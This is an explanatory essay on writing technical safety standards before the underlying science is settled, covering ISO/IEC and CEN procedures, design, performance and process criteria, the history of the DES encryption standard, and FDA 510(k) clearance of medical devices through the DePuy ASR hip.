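# Setting technical safety standards before the science is settled

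## What a safety standard is and what it needs from science

A technical standard is a document that sets rules or characteristics for repeated use, issued by a recognized body after the interested parties reach consensus. Many standards are meant to make products from different makers fit together, such as screws and nuts. A safety standard is meant to reduce the harm a product does. Committees have often had to write safety standards before anyone could measure safety well. They did so for encryption in the 1970s, then for medical devices and the software that controls dangerous machines, and they are doing so now for artificial intelligence (AI).

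The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary by ISO/IEC (2004) that its publishers confirmed again in February 2026. The entry for *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, repeats the definition and adds a note that standards "should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". An earlier version by ISO (1976) made this basis part of the definition, so a document without it did not count as a standard. It is now only recommended, so a text that a committee approves with little science behind it is still a standard.

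### Who writes standards, and how

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the two main global standards bodies. Each has one national member body per country, and the two work jointly on information technology, including AI. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, with members in 34 countries and more than 200,000 experts, according to the two organizations' *European Standards*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, is a US government agency that researches measurement, publishes guidelines and standards, and sends its staff to other bodies' committees. Private organizations write most American standards, and NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) describes the federal government as one participant among many.

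The 21st edition of the *Directives, Part 1*, by ISO/IEC (2026), sets out the current global procedure. Someone, usually a national body, proposes a project, and the members of the relevant committee have 12 weeks to vote on it. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five members must promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a draft. According to ISO, the group's members act as independent experts, not as national delegates. The committee has at least eight weeks to comment on the draft, and may go through several drafts before its chair decides there is consensus.

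In the next stage, the enquiry, every national body has 12 weeks to consult people in its country, comment and vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee then makes technical changes, it normally sends out a final draft for a six-week vote with the same thresholds. With the default periods, the ballots and comment rounds alone take 38 weeks. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though this deadline can be extended once by up to a year.

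Consensus in this system means general agreement, without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders judge whether opposition counts as sustained, and opponents have a right to be heard but no veto. The procedure measures agreement, so if a national body finds a criterion poorly supported, it can vote no and give technical reasons, but the criterion still passes if too few others share its view. The rules do make one useful allowance for evidence by excluding from the deadline the time a project spends comparing test results between laboratories.

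CEN and CENELEC follow a similar process, with national votes weighted by population (CEN/TC 278, *How we work*). Their members have heavier duties, however. Once a European project starts, they must stop national work on the same subject. Once the standard is published, they must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. This gives manufacturers a single market, but it also removes the national variants that would have allowed a comparison of results.

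Late evidence is hard to incorporate in either system. ISO and IEC allow no technical changes after the final vote and keep any comments for the next review. The voting policy in CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* goes further and does not list new scientific findings as a reason to change a yes vote. A member that voted yes at the enquiry should vote yes again unless the draft has changed substantially or a consultant has warned that the standard may not qualify as support for EU law.

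A European standard takes six years on average to develop. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed reforms to reduce that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council still need to agree to the proposal. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also shortening their own process. Their *Improving the EN Development Process* sets the final vote at four weeks from late 2026. From early 2027, a draft that passes the enquiry without later technical changes will go straight to publication.

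Committees working on an immature subject can publish documents weaker than a full standard. Under the ISO and IEC rules, they can publish a Technical Specification when a subject is "still under development", and competing specifications may exist side by side. To meet an urgent market need, they can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which lapses after six years at most unless they convert it into another type of document. A Technical Report contains only information, not requirements.

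Committees review standards periodically after publication. Each ISO or IEC standard has a "stability date", until which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, this period is at most five years. The committee then confirms, revises or withdraws the standard. It can confirm a standard any number of times, for up to 12 years each time, and can start a revision at any time. European standards are reviewed within five years. NIST reports that most standards organizations do not track the impact of their standards, and that the figures they may have, such as sales and downloads, are loose proxies. A committee reviewing a standard may well not know whether it has prevented any accidents.

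### How a voluntary document gains force

An ISO standard is voluntary unless something else, most directly a law, makes it obligatory. Coglianese (2022) notes that lawmakers can make a private standard binding by referring to it in a legal text, and that standards sometimes replace government regulation altogether. In the United States, such a reference gives the standard the force of law, as if the government had printed it in full, according to the Office of the Federal Register. Readers generally still have to pay for a copy. The European Union takes a softer approach. A company that meets a harmonised standard, which is one written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

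A law that refers to a standard can also fix which version applies. The US Department of Energy's worker-safety rules, which FindLaw reproduces, adopt several standards as they stood on the day of approval. If the standards body later amends one of them, the legal duty stays the same until the department amends its own rule, which may be years later.

Buyers, insurers and lawsuits also put pressure on manufacturers to meet standards. A hospital or a ministry can refuse to buy equipment without a certificate. A manufacturer can write a standard into its contracts with suppliers, and an insurer can make coverage depend on compliance. In court, an injured person can cite a standard that the manufacturer ignored as evidence of negligence, and a manufacturer can cite its compliance as evidence of care, though American courts generally treat neither as conclusive. Few of these buyers, insurers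 and judges can check whether the criterion behind the certificate works.

Conformity assessment is the work of showing that a product or an organization meets a standard. A laboratory tests the product, an auditor examines the organization, or the maker declares compliance. NIST points out that assessment cannot begin until someone has defined the practice to check. If the criterion is poor, even an accurate certificate does not make anyone safer.

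### Design, performance and process criteria

A criterion is the thing that an assessor has to check. Coglianese sorts regulatory rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they aim at one contributor to a problem or at the problem as a whole. A design criterion commands a specific means, such as a named material. A performance criterion fixes a measured result and leaves the means open. A process criterion fixes what an organization must do and record, whatever the result. (The remaining box in his scheme holds the general duty to avoid harm, with liability for those who fail.)

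A pressure vessel illustrates what each kind requires. One example is a steel cylinder with a radius of 0.5 metres that holds compressed air at 2 megapascals (MPa), about 20 times atmospheric pressure. The air pushes outward and stretches the steel around the circumference. If the wall is thin, the stress in the steel is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness.

A design criterion might require a wall at least 10 millimetres thick, made of a named steel that breaks at 400 MPa. The stress is then 2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 100 MPa, which leaves a safety margin of four. The assessor can check the wall with little more than a gauge and the steel mill's certificate. To write the rule, however, the committee needs the formula, the strength of the steel, the effect of welds and some grounds for thinking that a margin of four is enough. The rule can also block improvements.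 The assessor would have to reject a 5-millimetre wall made of steel twice as strong, even though it would have the same safety margin.

Under a performance criterion, the vessel might have to hold water at 3 MPa for half an hour without leaking or bending out of shape. (Pressurised water stores far less energy than pressurised air, so a vessel that fails the test is much less likely to explode.) The maker may now use any steel and any thickness. The committee no longer has to know the best way to build a tank, but it does have to know that the test predicts what happens in use. Suppose rust removes 0.2 millimetres of the wall each year. The 10-millimetre tank passes easily on delivery, but after 25 years its wall is 5 millimetres thick, the stress at working pressure has doubled and the margin has fallen to two. The delivery test could not have revealed this, so the committee must also know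 about rust and require later tests.

A process criterion might require the operator to list the hazards, name a responsible engineer, choose and justify an inspection schedule, keep records and investigate failures. An auditor can check all of this knowing very little about steel. If their paperwork is in order, one firm could pass with a 10-millimetre wall and another with a 3-millimetre wall, which has a margin of only 1.2. A good process should catch the thin wall. Whether it does depends on how firms behave, and the evidence has to come from comparing accidents at firms that follow the process with accidents at firms that do not.

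Committees may still have good reasons to choose a process criterion. *Management-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Lazer, argues that the approach can work when firms differ widely and regulators find the results hard to monitor, though it concedes that "good management" remains an ambiguous idea. NIST calls process-oriented frameworks for AI especially important while the field lacks the metrics for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) that performance criteria would need. Committees may therefore turn to process criteria when they cannot yet measure the result, which is also when it is hardest to tell whether the process helps.

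Real standards mix the three kinds. The Mercatus Center, a research centre in Virginia, cites a 2003 paper by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead that places pure design and pure performance rules at the two ends of a spectrum. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues observe in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* that agencies often default to design rules even though performance rules are the accepted best practice. This is probably partly because design rules are easy to check, for example by measuring a wall.

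### What a settled science supplies

The pressure vessel is an easy case because the committee can draw on a settled science, which supplies four things.

1. An agreed account of the hazard. Engineers agree that a tank bursts when the stress exceeds what the steel or the weld can bear, and they agree on what raises the stress.
2. A valid measure of the hazard. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. Two laboratories that get the same figure have shown that the test is repeatable, and they could both be measuring the wrong thing. Wall thickness and pressure are good measures because they bear on whether the tank will burst.
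3. Evidence that the control reduces harm. Tanks that meet the rule should burst less often in service than tanks that do not. A calculation gives a reason to expect this, and accident records can confirm it.
4. An object stable enough for old results to hold. Steel of a given grade behaves next year as it does this year, so tests on one tank say something about the next thousand.

The questions for every later case, from the encryption standard of the 1970s to the AI standards of 2026, are whether the committee had each of these when it wrote its rules and whether anyone supplied the missing ones afterwards. A field can have some without the others, such as precise measurements of something that has little to do with harm, or sound evidence about a product that its maker has since replaced.

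The kinds of criteria also differ in what they require. A design criterion specifies how something is built, so it depends heavily on that construction staying the same. A performance criterion can still apply after the construction changes, as long as the test remains valid. A process criterion can be applied without any measure of the hazard, but then certification doesn't show whether the risk went down.

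Waiting until all four are in place has risks too. NIST warns that a standard written before there is enough technical understanding may be "ill-founded or even counterproductive", but also that a standard is useless if the technology has moved on by the time it arrives. It adds that AI is changing so fast that existing procedures may not keep up. NIST has sorted AI topics by how ready they are for standards.

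A criterion can be wrong, premature or outdated, and the remedies differ. A wrong criterion does not reduce the harm even when everyone meets it. A rule that set wall thickness by the tank's volume alone would be wrong, because stress depends on the radius, and a short, wide tank could pass with a dangerously thin wall. The committee should replace such a rule. A premature criterion is one that a committee adopts before there is evidence that meeting it reduces harm. If a committee had required 10 millimetres before anyone had tested the steel, the rule would have been premature even though the number later proved sound, and the remedy would have been to run the tests. An outdated criterion once had good evidence behind it, but conditions have since changed. If operators fill the same tank with hydrogen, which can make some steels brittle, decades of evidence from compressed air no longer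 settle whether 10 millimetres is enough.

Lock-in occurs when a criterion persists after better evidence is available, because changing it has become expensive or difficult. Factories may be tooled for 10-millimetre plate, inspectors may need retraining, or laws may cite the old edition.

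## The Data Encryption Standard, 1973 to 2005

In May 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, renamed NIST in 1988) asked the public for an encryption algorithm, an exact procedure for scrambling data so that only someone with a secret key can read it. The Bureau wanted to protect unclassified government data, and hardly anyone outside the military and intelligence services knew how. A background paper in the *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* by Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) reports fewer than 50 cryptographic researchers outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government and breaks those of others. Four or five colleges taught the subject, the textbooks were elementary, and there was no professional society to consult. Companies sold encryption devices, but the typical customer could not tell a good one from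 a bad one.

The Bureau wanted a single algorithm so that any two computers could exchange encrypted data. The algorithm had to be completely public, with its security depending only on the secrecy of the key, and offer "a known level of protection". The first call produced nothing suitable. IBM answered a second call, in August 1974, with a cipher it had developed partly because a bank wanted to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The Bureau had few experts of its own, so it asked NSA to evaluate the cipher.

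This made some outsiders suspicious. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls reasoning, while at Stanford University, that NSA would not want a strong national standard because it might be unable to read messages encrypted with it, but would be badly embarrassed if caught endorsing a weak one. The Bureau published IBM's algorithm in March 1975, heard the critics at two workshops in 1976, and issued the algorithm unchanged in January 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), or Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46.

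### How the cipher works

DES is a block cipher that encrypts data in fixed blocks of 64 bits (zeros and ones), enough for eight typed characters. The same 56-bit key encrypts and decrypts. The cipher splits each block into two halves and repeats the same operation for 16 rounds. In each round, it mixes one half with 48 of the key bits, passes the result through eight S-boxes, combines the output with the other half, and swaps the halves.

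An S-box, or substitution box, is a fixed table that replaces six bits with four. If the input to the first S-box is 011011, the two outer bits, 0 and 1, select row 1, and the four inner bits, 1101, select column 13 (rows and columns count from zero). The table has a 5 there, so the output is 0101. If the last input bit changes to 0, the outer bits select row 0 instead, where the table has a 9, and the output is 1001. Changing one input bit has changed two output bits, and after several rounds a small change affects the whole block.

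The S-boxes matter so much because they are the only nonlinear step in the cipher. An attacker could write a fully linear cipher as simple equations and solve them for the key. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM mathematicians who designed the S-boxes, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that DES would be trivial to break if the S-boxes were linear too.

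DES was a design criterion, and the Bureau called it a "design standard". An assessor checked that a chip turned given inputs into the correct outputs, which showed that the chip followed the algorithm but not that the algorithm was secure. A performance criterion would have needed a way to measure security, which nobody had. Julian Bigelow, who chaired the second workshop, said there was no way to prove that a mathematical shortcut did not exist.

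The Bureau settled for two conditions: no known way to recover the key should be easier than trying every possible key, and trying every key should cost more than the data were worth. Anyone could estimate the cost of that search, and people did so over the next two decades.

### The dispute over 56 bits

IBM and NSA negotiated the key length. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff study *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient but had not tampered with the design. According to NSA's own history, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the agency pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

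A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 64-bit key would have multiplied an attacker's work by 256, and a 48-bit key would have divided it by 256.

Diffie and his Stanford colleague Martin Hellman argued that a wealthy attacker could already search all the keys. They brought a design for a search machine to the first workshop in August 1976 and published it the next year in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Diffie and Hellman, 1977). The machine would have a million special chips, each testing a million keys per second, and could test all 7.2 × 10^16 keys in about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. On average, it would find the right key after 10 hours. They estimated that the machine would cost $20 million, or about $5,000 for each key it found, and expected the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within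 ten years.

The industry engineers at the workshop doubted this, according to *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976). They objected that existing designs for DES chips needed 40 microseconds or more per key, not one, and that the fast technology Diffie had in mind was several years from mass production. They estimated that a million-chip machine would cost $72 million and be completed in 1990, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. At the second workshop, Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, guessed that the machine would cost about $200 million and that nobody would ever build it.

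These estimates were closer to the critics' position than they looked. *The Data Encryption Standard*, a 1988 history by Bureau staff members Smid and Branstad, reports that potential users considered the key adequate for 10 to 15 years. A machine finished in 1990 would have arrived within that period, and a large government could have afforded even $200 million. An NBS official conceded at the second workshop that 56 bits might not be enough against an attacker with more than $50 million to spend. The participants disagreed mainly about which attackers the standard should protect against. They judged it good enough for business, but Robert Morris of Bell Labs warned that it was not secure against attackers with political or military aims.

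A longer key also raised practical concerns. Chip makers told the Bureau that they could barely fit DES onto one chip, and that a more complex version might take them up to two years longer. Diffie replied that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key, and he and Hellman recommended 128 to 256 bits. Smid and Branstad later wrote that the key "could have been longer at little additional cost", but that people had also worried about losing permission to export the devices.

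The second workshop concluded that a 48-bit key would be too short, that 56 bits were acceptable, and that 64 would have been better but did not justify a delay. Hellman himself said he was prepared to agree that DES was probably the best standard available at the time. "A standard is not immutable and can always be changed later," said Herbert Bright, a software consultant who wanted it adopted.

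### What a search cost in practice

For twenty years the public evidence consisted of paper designs. The most convincing was *Efficient DES Key Search*, which Michael Wiener of the Canadian laboratory Bell-Northern Research presented in 1993. He described in detail a $1 million machine that used only mature technology, to avoid guessing about the future, and calculated that it would find a key in 3.5 hours on average.

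Actual searches began in 1997, when the security company RSA offered a prize for recovering a DES key. Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet found the key in five months. In early 1998 another group found a second key in 39 days. Diffie pointed out that such networks were suitable for contests but not for spying, since a spy needs private equipment.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, then built a private machine in less than a year for under $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found a key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys per second, according to EFF's announcement. At that speed, testing every key takes about nine and a half days, so finding one takes just under five days on average. The 56-hour search was somewhat lucky, because the machine found the key after testing only about a quarter of the possibilities. In January 1999 the same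 machine and a worldwide network of volunteers tested more than 240 billion keys per second and found another key in under 23 hours, according to EFF (1999).

The machine had more than 37,000 search units, according to Rambus, which later bought the firm of the machine's principal designer. Each chip held 24 units, and each unit tested 2.5 million keys per second, according to O'Reilly, which published the plans. The machine therefore had about 1,500 chips that each tested 60 million keys per second, whereas Diffie and Hellman had imagined a million chips that each tested one million.

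The critics look less accurate when the machines are compared by cost. Their design was supposed to test 50,000 keys per second for each dollar, and EFF's machine tested about 350,000, only seven times as many after 21 years. Hellman had said at the workshop that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years, a rate that implies an improvement of more than 10,000 times. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of EFF's budget went on design work, and a large production run would have spread that cost over many machines. Still, the 1977 price was probably too low. The critics were right in their main claim, that ordinary progress in electronics would make it feasible to find the key while people were still relying on it.

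Neither Diffie nor NIST reports a theft committed by searching for a DES key. An intelligence agency reading messages this way would have kept quiet about it, so the harm from the short key is unknown. Ordinary criminals had easier methods. Smid and Branstad observed in 1988 that most secure systems could be defeated for much less than the tens of millions of dollars it then cost to break DES.

### The secret design of the S-boxes

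The other dispute was about the S-boxes, tables that were public although the reasons for choosing them were not. Tuchman told the second workshop that IBM had inadvertently used classified design principles and that NSA had asked it not to reveal them. John Scantlin of the Lexar Corporation, which had analysed the cipher as a potential user, said his company knew how the algorithm worked but not why. He feared that the tables hid a trap door, a deliberate weakness that would let those who knew of it read the messages. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs wanted the Bureau to replace them with random tables. No one at the workshop could demonstrate a weakness, though people outside IBM and NSA had no way to check the claim of strength.

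Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a general method for attacking block ciphers, which they set out in full in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993). The attacker picks two messages that differ in a known way, has both encrypted, and compares the results. In each round the cipher combines both messages with the same key bits, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. The attacker can follow that difference without knowing the key until it reaches an S-box, which can turn it into any of several output differences, some more likely than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, for example, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs give the same output difference.

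Coppersmith's paper explains how much this helps. In the attacker's best pattern, three neighbouring S-boxes receive a difference in every second round, and the differences cancel out with a probability of 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. They must cancel six times for the pattern to hold for 12 rounds, which has a probability of about 1 in 1.6 × 10^14. Biham and Shamir calculated that they would need roughly 1.6 × 10^14 (2^47.2) messages.

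This is far fewer than the 7.2 × 10^16 trials of a full key search, but an attacker can run those trials on his own equipment. The differential attack requires him to get the victim's machine to encrypt over a million gigabytes of text of his choosing. The fastest DES chips that Smid and Branstad described in 1988 would have needed about seven years to encrypt that much text.

Coppersmith revealed that IBM's team had known of the technique by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. One of their rules was that changing a single input bit must change at least two output bits, as in the example above. The technique worked against many other ciphers, and after discussions with NSA the team kept it secret because they decided that publishing it would take away an advantage the United States had over other countries. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but Biham and Shamir's results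 support him. The S-boxes resisted the attack much better than random ones would have, so Sloane's proposal would have weakened the standard.

The designers had not fully foreseen linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. The attacker looks for simple equations between message bits, ciphertext bits and key bits that hold slightly more or less often than half the time. Over enough messages, these small biases reveal parts of the key. The attack needs about 10^14 bytes of text, a tenth of what the differential attack requires, and any text will do as long as the attacker has both the original and the encrypted version. The designers had checked that no single output bit of an S-box was close to a linear function of the inputs. To the best of Coppersmith's recollection, they had not checked combinations of output bits. Doing so would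 have made DES stronger against Matsui's attack, though Coppersmith still considered the attack much harder to carry out than a plain key search.

For the public, then, the S-boxes were a premature criterion that turned out to be sound. The secrecy also hurt other cipher designers. In 1988 and 1990, cryptographers used early forms of differential cryptanalysis against versions of FEAL, a cipher designed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. IBM and NSA had known about this kind of attack for well over a decade, but NTT's designers could not have read about it. De Meyer and Vaudenay note in *DES S-box Generator* that IBM's exact method of generating the S-boxes is still unknown.

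### Five-yearly reviews and the long replacement

The Bureau had answered its critics partly by promising to review DES every five years. It reviewed and reaffirmed the standard in 1983 and 1988. By then banks and the Treasury depended on it. The American National Standards Institute had adopted the algorithm in 1981, and committees had based further standards on it for cash-machine codes, bank messages and the handling of keys. One American clearing system used DES to protect payments worth $1.5 trillion a week. The Treasury had ordered that all its electronic payments carry a cryptographic check by 1988, and the equipment it certified for this had to use DES.

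The alternatives were also poor. In 1984 NSA had started a programme to replace DES, which it thought had become an attractive target because so many people used it. But the new algorithms would be secret, inside sealed chips that only approved companies could make. Smid and Branstad pointed out that this would rule out software versions and probably foreign manufacturers, which made the new algorithms of little use to an international bank. A reviewer in 1988 who saw that the DES key was becoming too short would still have had no better public standard to recommend.

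NIST reaffirmed DES again in 1993, the year of Wiener's design. It did not start work on a successor until 1997, although the second workshop had recommended in 1976 that such work continue. The reviews required a decision every five years but did not require anyone to prepare a replacement, and without one the easiest decision was to keep the standard.

Encrypting more than once with different keys was a partial remedy that needed no new algorithm. Encrypting twice adds much less to the effective key length than the doubling that several participants expected when they suggested it in 1976. An attacker with enough storage can encrypt a known message under every possible first key, decrypt the ciphertext under every possible second key, and look for a match in the middle. Triple DES works far better. The sender encrypts with one key, decrypts with a second, and encrypts again with the first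 or with a third, for an effective key length of 112 or 168 bits. If all the keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES, so new equipment can still communicate with old. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective by William Burr, says that Tuchman and the Bureau knew about this option in the 1970s but did not stress it in public.

In late 1999, more than a year after EFF's machine found its first key, the government approved the last version of the standard, FIPS 46-3 (NIST, *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard*, 1999). This version recommended triple DES. Around that time, American financial companies still relied almost entirely on DES to encrypt transactions. Diffie had predicted this in 1998, when he wrote that no proof of insecurity would outweigh the world's investment in DES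 equipment.

In 2001 the government approved the successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which came out of a public competition. NIST (2004) proposed withdrawing DES, and the withdrawal took effect in May 2005 because the cipher "no longer provides the security that is needed" (NIST, 2005). Triple DES remained as a recommendation, which NIST withdrew at the start of 2024. DES had been a federal standard for 28 years, almost twice the longest lifetime its users had expected. Instructions for building a machine that broke it had been public for nearly seven of those years.

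### A weak parameter and a subject to study

One can see this history as a failure. The Bureau fixed a key length that experts had called too short before publication, and so many products then relied on it that replacing it took decades. In the terms of the previous section, 56 bits was an outdated criterion. It was adequate against most attackers in 1977 but became inadequate as computers improved, roughly within the period its supporters had forecast. The lock-in came afterwards, when the key was clearly too short but equipment using it was already widespread.

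The other reading is that DES created the science it had lacked. Burr writes that the standard "jump started" the study of encryption outside the military, and that a generation of researchers learned to break ciphers by practising on it. NIST is praising its own standard, but independent work suggests the same. Adams and Tavares, two Canadian researchers, wrote in 1990 that the S-boxes of DES were of particular interest partly because some of the criteria behind them had never been published. Differential and linear cryptanalysis both became famous through attacks on DES. DES does not deserve all the credit, because public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976, was also attracting mathematicians to the field then.

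Both readings are right, but the scientific benefit does not justify the short key. Researchers could study DES because the Bureau had published the whole algorithm, and they could have studied a version with a longer key just as well. With a 64-bit key, an average search on EFF's machine would have taken more than three years. With the 128-bit key that Diffie and Hellman had asked for, no machine then imaginable could have finished one. A longer key would have delayed the standard's adoption by perhaps two years and possibly reduced export sales.

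## Medical devices judged by comparison with older devices, 1976 to 2026

In May 1976, the US Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review medical devices before they went on sale, as it already did for drugs. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the FDA's earlier powers over devices dated from 1938, when lawmakers were worried about "quack machines" and orthopaedic shoes, and covered only adulterated or falsely labelled products. The 1938 law still applied in the 1970s, when surgeons were implanting heart valves and pacemakers.

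The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device for the womb, helped to change this. It went on sale in 1970 as safe and effective, but a disturbing number of users became pregnant or developed serious infections, and a few died. Congress also held hearings on catheters, defibrillators, heart valves and pacemakers. A government committee under Theodore Cooper, director of the national heart institute, had searched the medical literature for injuries. It estimated that devices had injured 10,000 people in ten years and killed 731 of them, according to the textbook chapter *The FDA*. Most of the problems involved heart valves, pacemakers and intrauterine devices. Nobody knew how many devices were in use, so the figures showed that there was a problem but not how risky any type of device was.

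The Cooper Committee's 1970 report proposed three classes of device, according to how much regulation each needed, and Congress adopted a similar scheme. Class I covers simple products such as bedpans, for which general rules on manufacturing and labelling are enough. Class II covers devices of moderate risk, for which Congress expected the FDA to write performance standards. Class III covers devices, such as pacemakers, that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and about which too little is known to write such a standard. Where the science was this unsettled, Congress intended each manufacturer to supply evidence about its own product.

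### Two routes to market

Congress intended Class III devices to go through premarket approval. The manufacturer submits detailed evidence, usually including clinical tests, and the FDA decides whether this evidence gives "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. The evidence is not always strong. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist who wants stricter rules, points out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that approval does not always require a randomized trial.

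Congress could not require premarket approval for every device at once. Hospitals needed the devices they already used, so products on sale before 28 May 1976 could stay on the market until the FDA called for evidence on their type. That exception alone would have protected the old manufacturers from competition and kept improvements off the market, so Congress added a second. A new device could skip premarket approval if it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The manufacturer notifies the FDA under section 510(k) of the law, and the FDA "clears" the device if it agrees that the two are substantially equivalent.

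The second route, 510(k) clearance, took far less time and money. The Supreme Court cited congressional testimony from 1987 that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a 510(k) review. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the cost per device at $111,000 to $828,000 for approval and $50 to $2,000 for clearance.

Congress expected the FDA to work through the old Class III devices fairly quickly, but the agency could not keep up. By 1983 about 1,100 new Class III devices had reached the market, nearly 1,000 of them through 510(k). In 1990 the share was still 80 percent. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested, found that the agency had never written the planned standards for the vast majority of Class II device types. The FDA came to judge these devices, too, by comparison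 with a predicate.

### How equivalence stands in for evidence

Under the definition Congress enacted in 1990, the reviewer first checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If it does, the reviewer compares the two devices' materials, design, energy source and other technological features. If these are the same, the new device is equivalent. If they differ significantly, the manufacturer has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. The FDA may then ask for clinical data, but usually does not.

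Comparison with an older device is a sensible way to review a small change to a well-understood product. If a manufacturer moves a switch on an infusion pump, doctors would learn very little from a new trial in patients. Many devices also have too few users for a large trial before sale, as the Institute of Medicine acknowledged.

The comparison shows only that a new device is about as safe as an older one, and in most cases nobody had established how safe the older one was. The advisory panels that classified the devices of the 1970s considered the risks of each type of device but did not evaluate individual products. The FDA therefore cleared many later devices by comparing them with products it had never assessed.

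In October 1982 Medtronic notified the FDA of a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Within about two months the FDA found it equivalent to older leads, but said this was not an endorsement of the lead's safety. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. When she sued under state law, Medtronic argued that federal regulation barred her claims. The Supreme Court let them proceed, partly because the 510(k) review had not required the lead to have any particular design. In 2008 the Court barred state-law claims over a device with premarket approval, because the FDA had held the manufacturer to an approved specification.

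Errors can also build up from one comparison to the next. Suppose reviewers accept a new lead if it survives at least 97 percent as many bends as its predicate. After ten generations, each 3 percent worse than the one before, the lead survives only about 74 percent (0.97^10) as many bends as the original, though no reviewer has seen a difference of more than 3 percent. The 1990 law made such chains easier by explicitly allowing predicates that came to market after 1976.

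Researchers call this predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, blames it partly on the loose meaning of "intended use", which has let significantly altered and even novel devices pass as equivalent to established ones. It also cites an estimate that about 4.3 percent of devices name a recalled device as their predicate. Manufacturers may do so unless the FDA or a court has ordered the older device off the market.

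It is less clear how often reviewers stop a chain. In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, about 15 percent of decisions on Class II and III devices involved new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5 percent of those devices equivalent. That figure leaves out applications that never reached a decision. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* reports that in 2015 the FDA found equivalence in 85 percent of the 510(k) applications it accepted for review and approved 98 percent of premarket approval applications. Pass rates are a poor measure of strictness, because manufacturers that expect to fail may not apply.

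### The ancestry of one hip implant

An artificial hip has a ball, fixed to a stem in the thigh bone, that turns in a cup in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, both surfaces are usually an alloy of cobalt and chromium. They shed tiny particles as they rub together, which can inflame the tissue around the joint. A patient whose hip fails needs a second operation, called a revision.

The ASR, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, reached American patients through a series of comparisons with older devices. In October 2000, the FDA cleared one device in that series, a metal lining for DePuy's Pinnacle cup. The lining took a 28-millimetre ball, and the application, reproduced in Innolitics' *Pinnacle Metal-on-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners*, called the lining "nearly identical" to that of an earlier DePuy cup. A version for a 36-millimetre ball followed.

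In August 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR cup, with balls of 39 to 55 millimetres. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) listed its predicates as the two Pinnacle linings, a metal hip from another company and a set of adapter sleeves. The Pinnacle lining locked into a separate shell, whereas the ASR cup was a single piece. In July 2008 the FDA cleared balls of 57 to 63 millimetres and cups to fit them. The application for these, as given in Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*, listed seven predicates and said DePuy was simply making a change "to add additional cup sizes".

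Over eight years the ball had grown from 28 to as much as 63 millimetres. When a leg swings through a given angle, the surface of the largest ball slides 2.25 times as far as the smallest ball's. Larger balls are harder to dislocate, but it was not obvious in advance how they would affect wear. Surgeons needed results from patients to find out, but Innolitics lists no clinical data for either the 2000 or the 2008 application.

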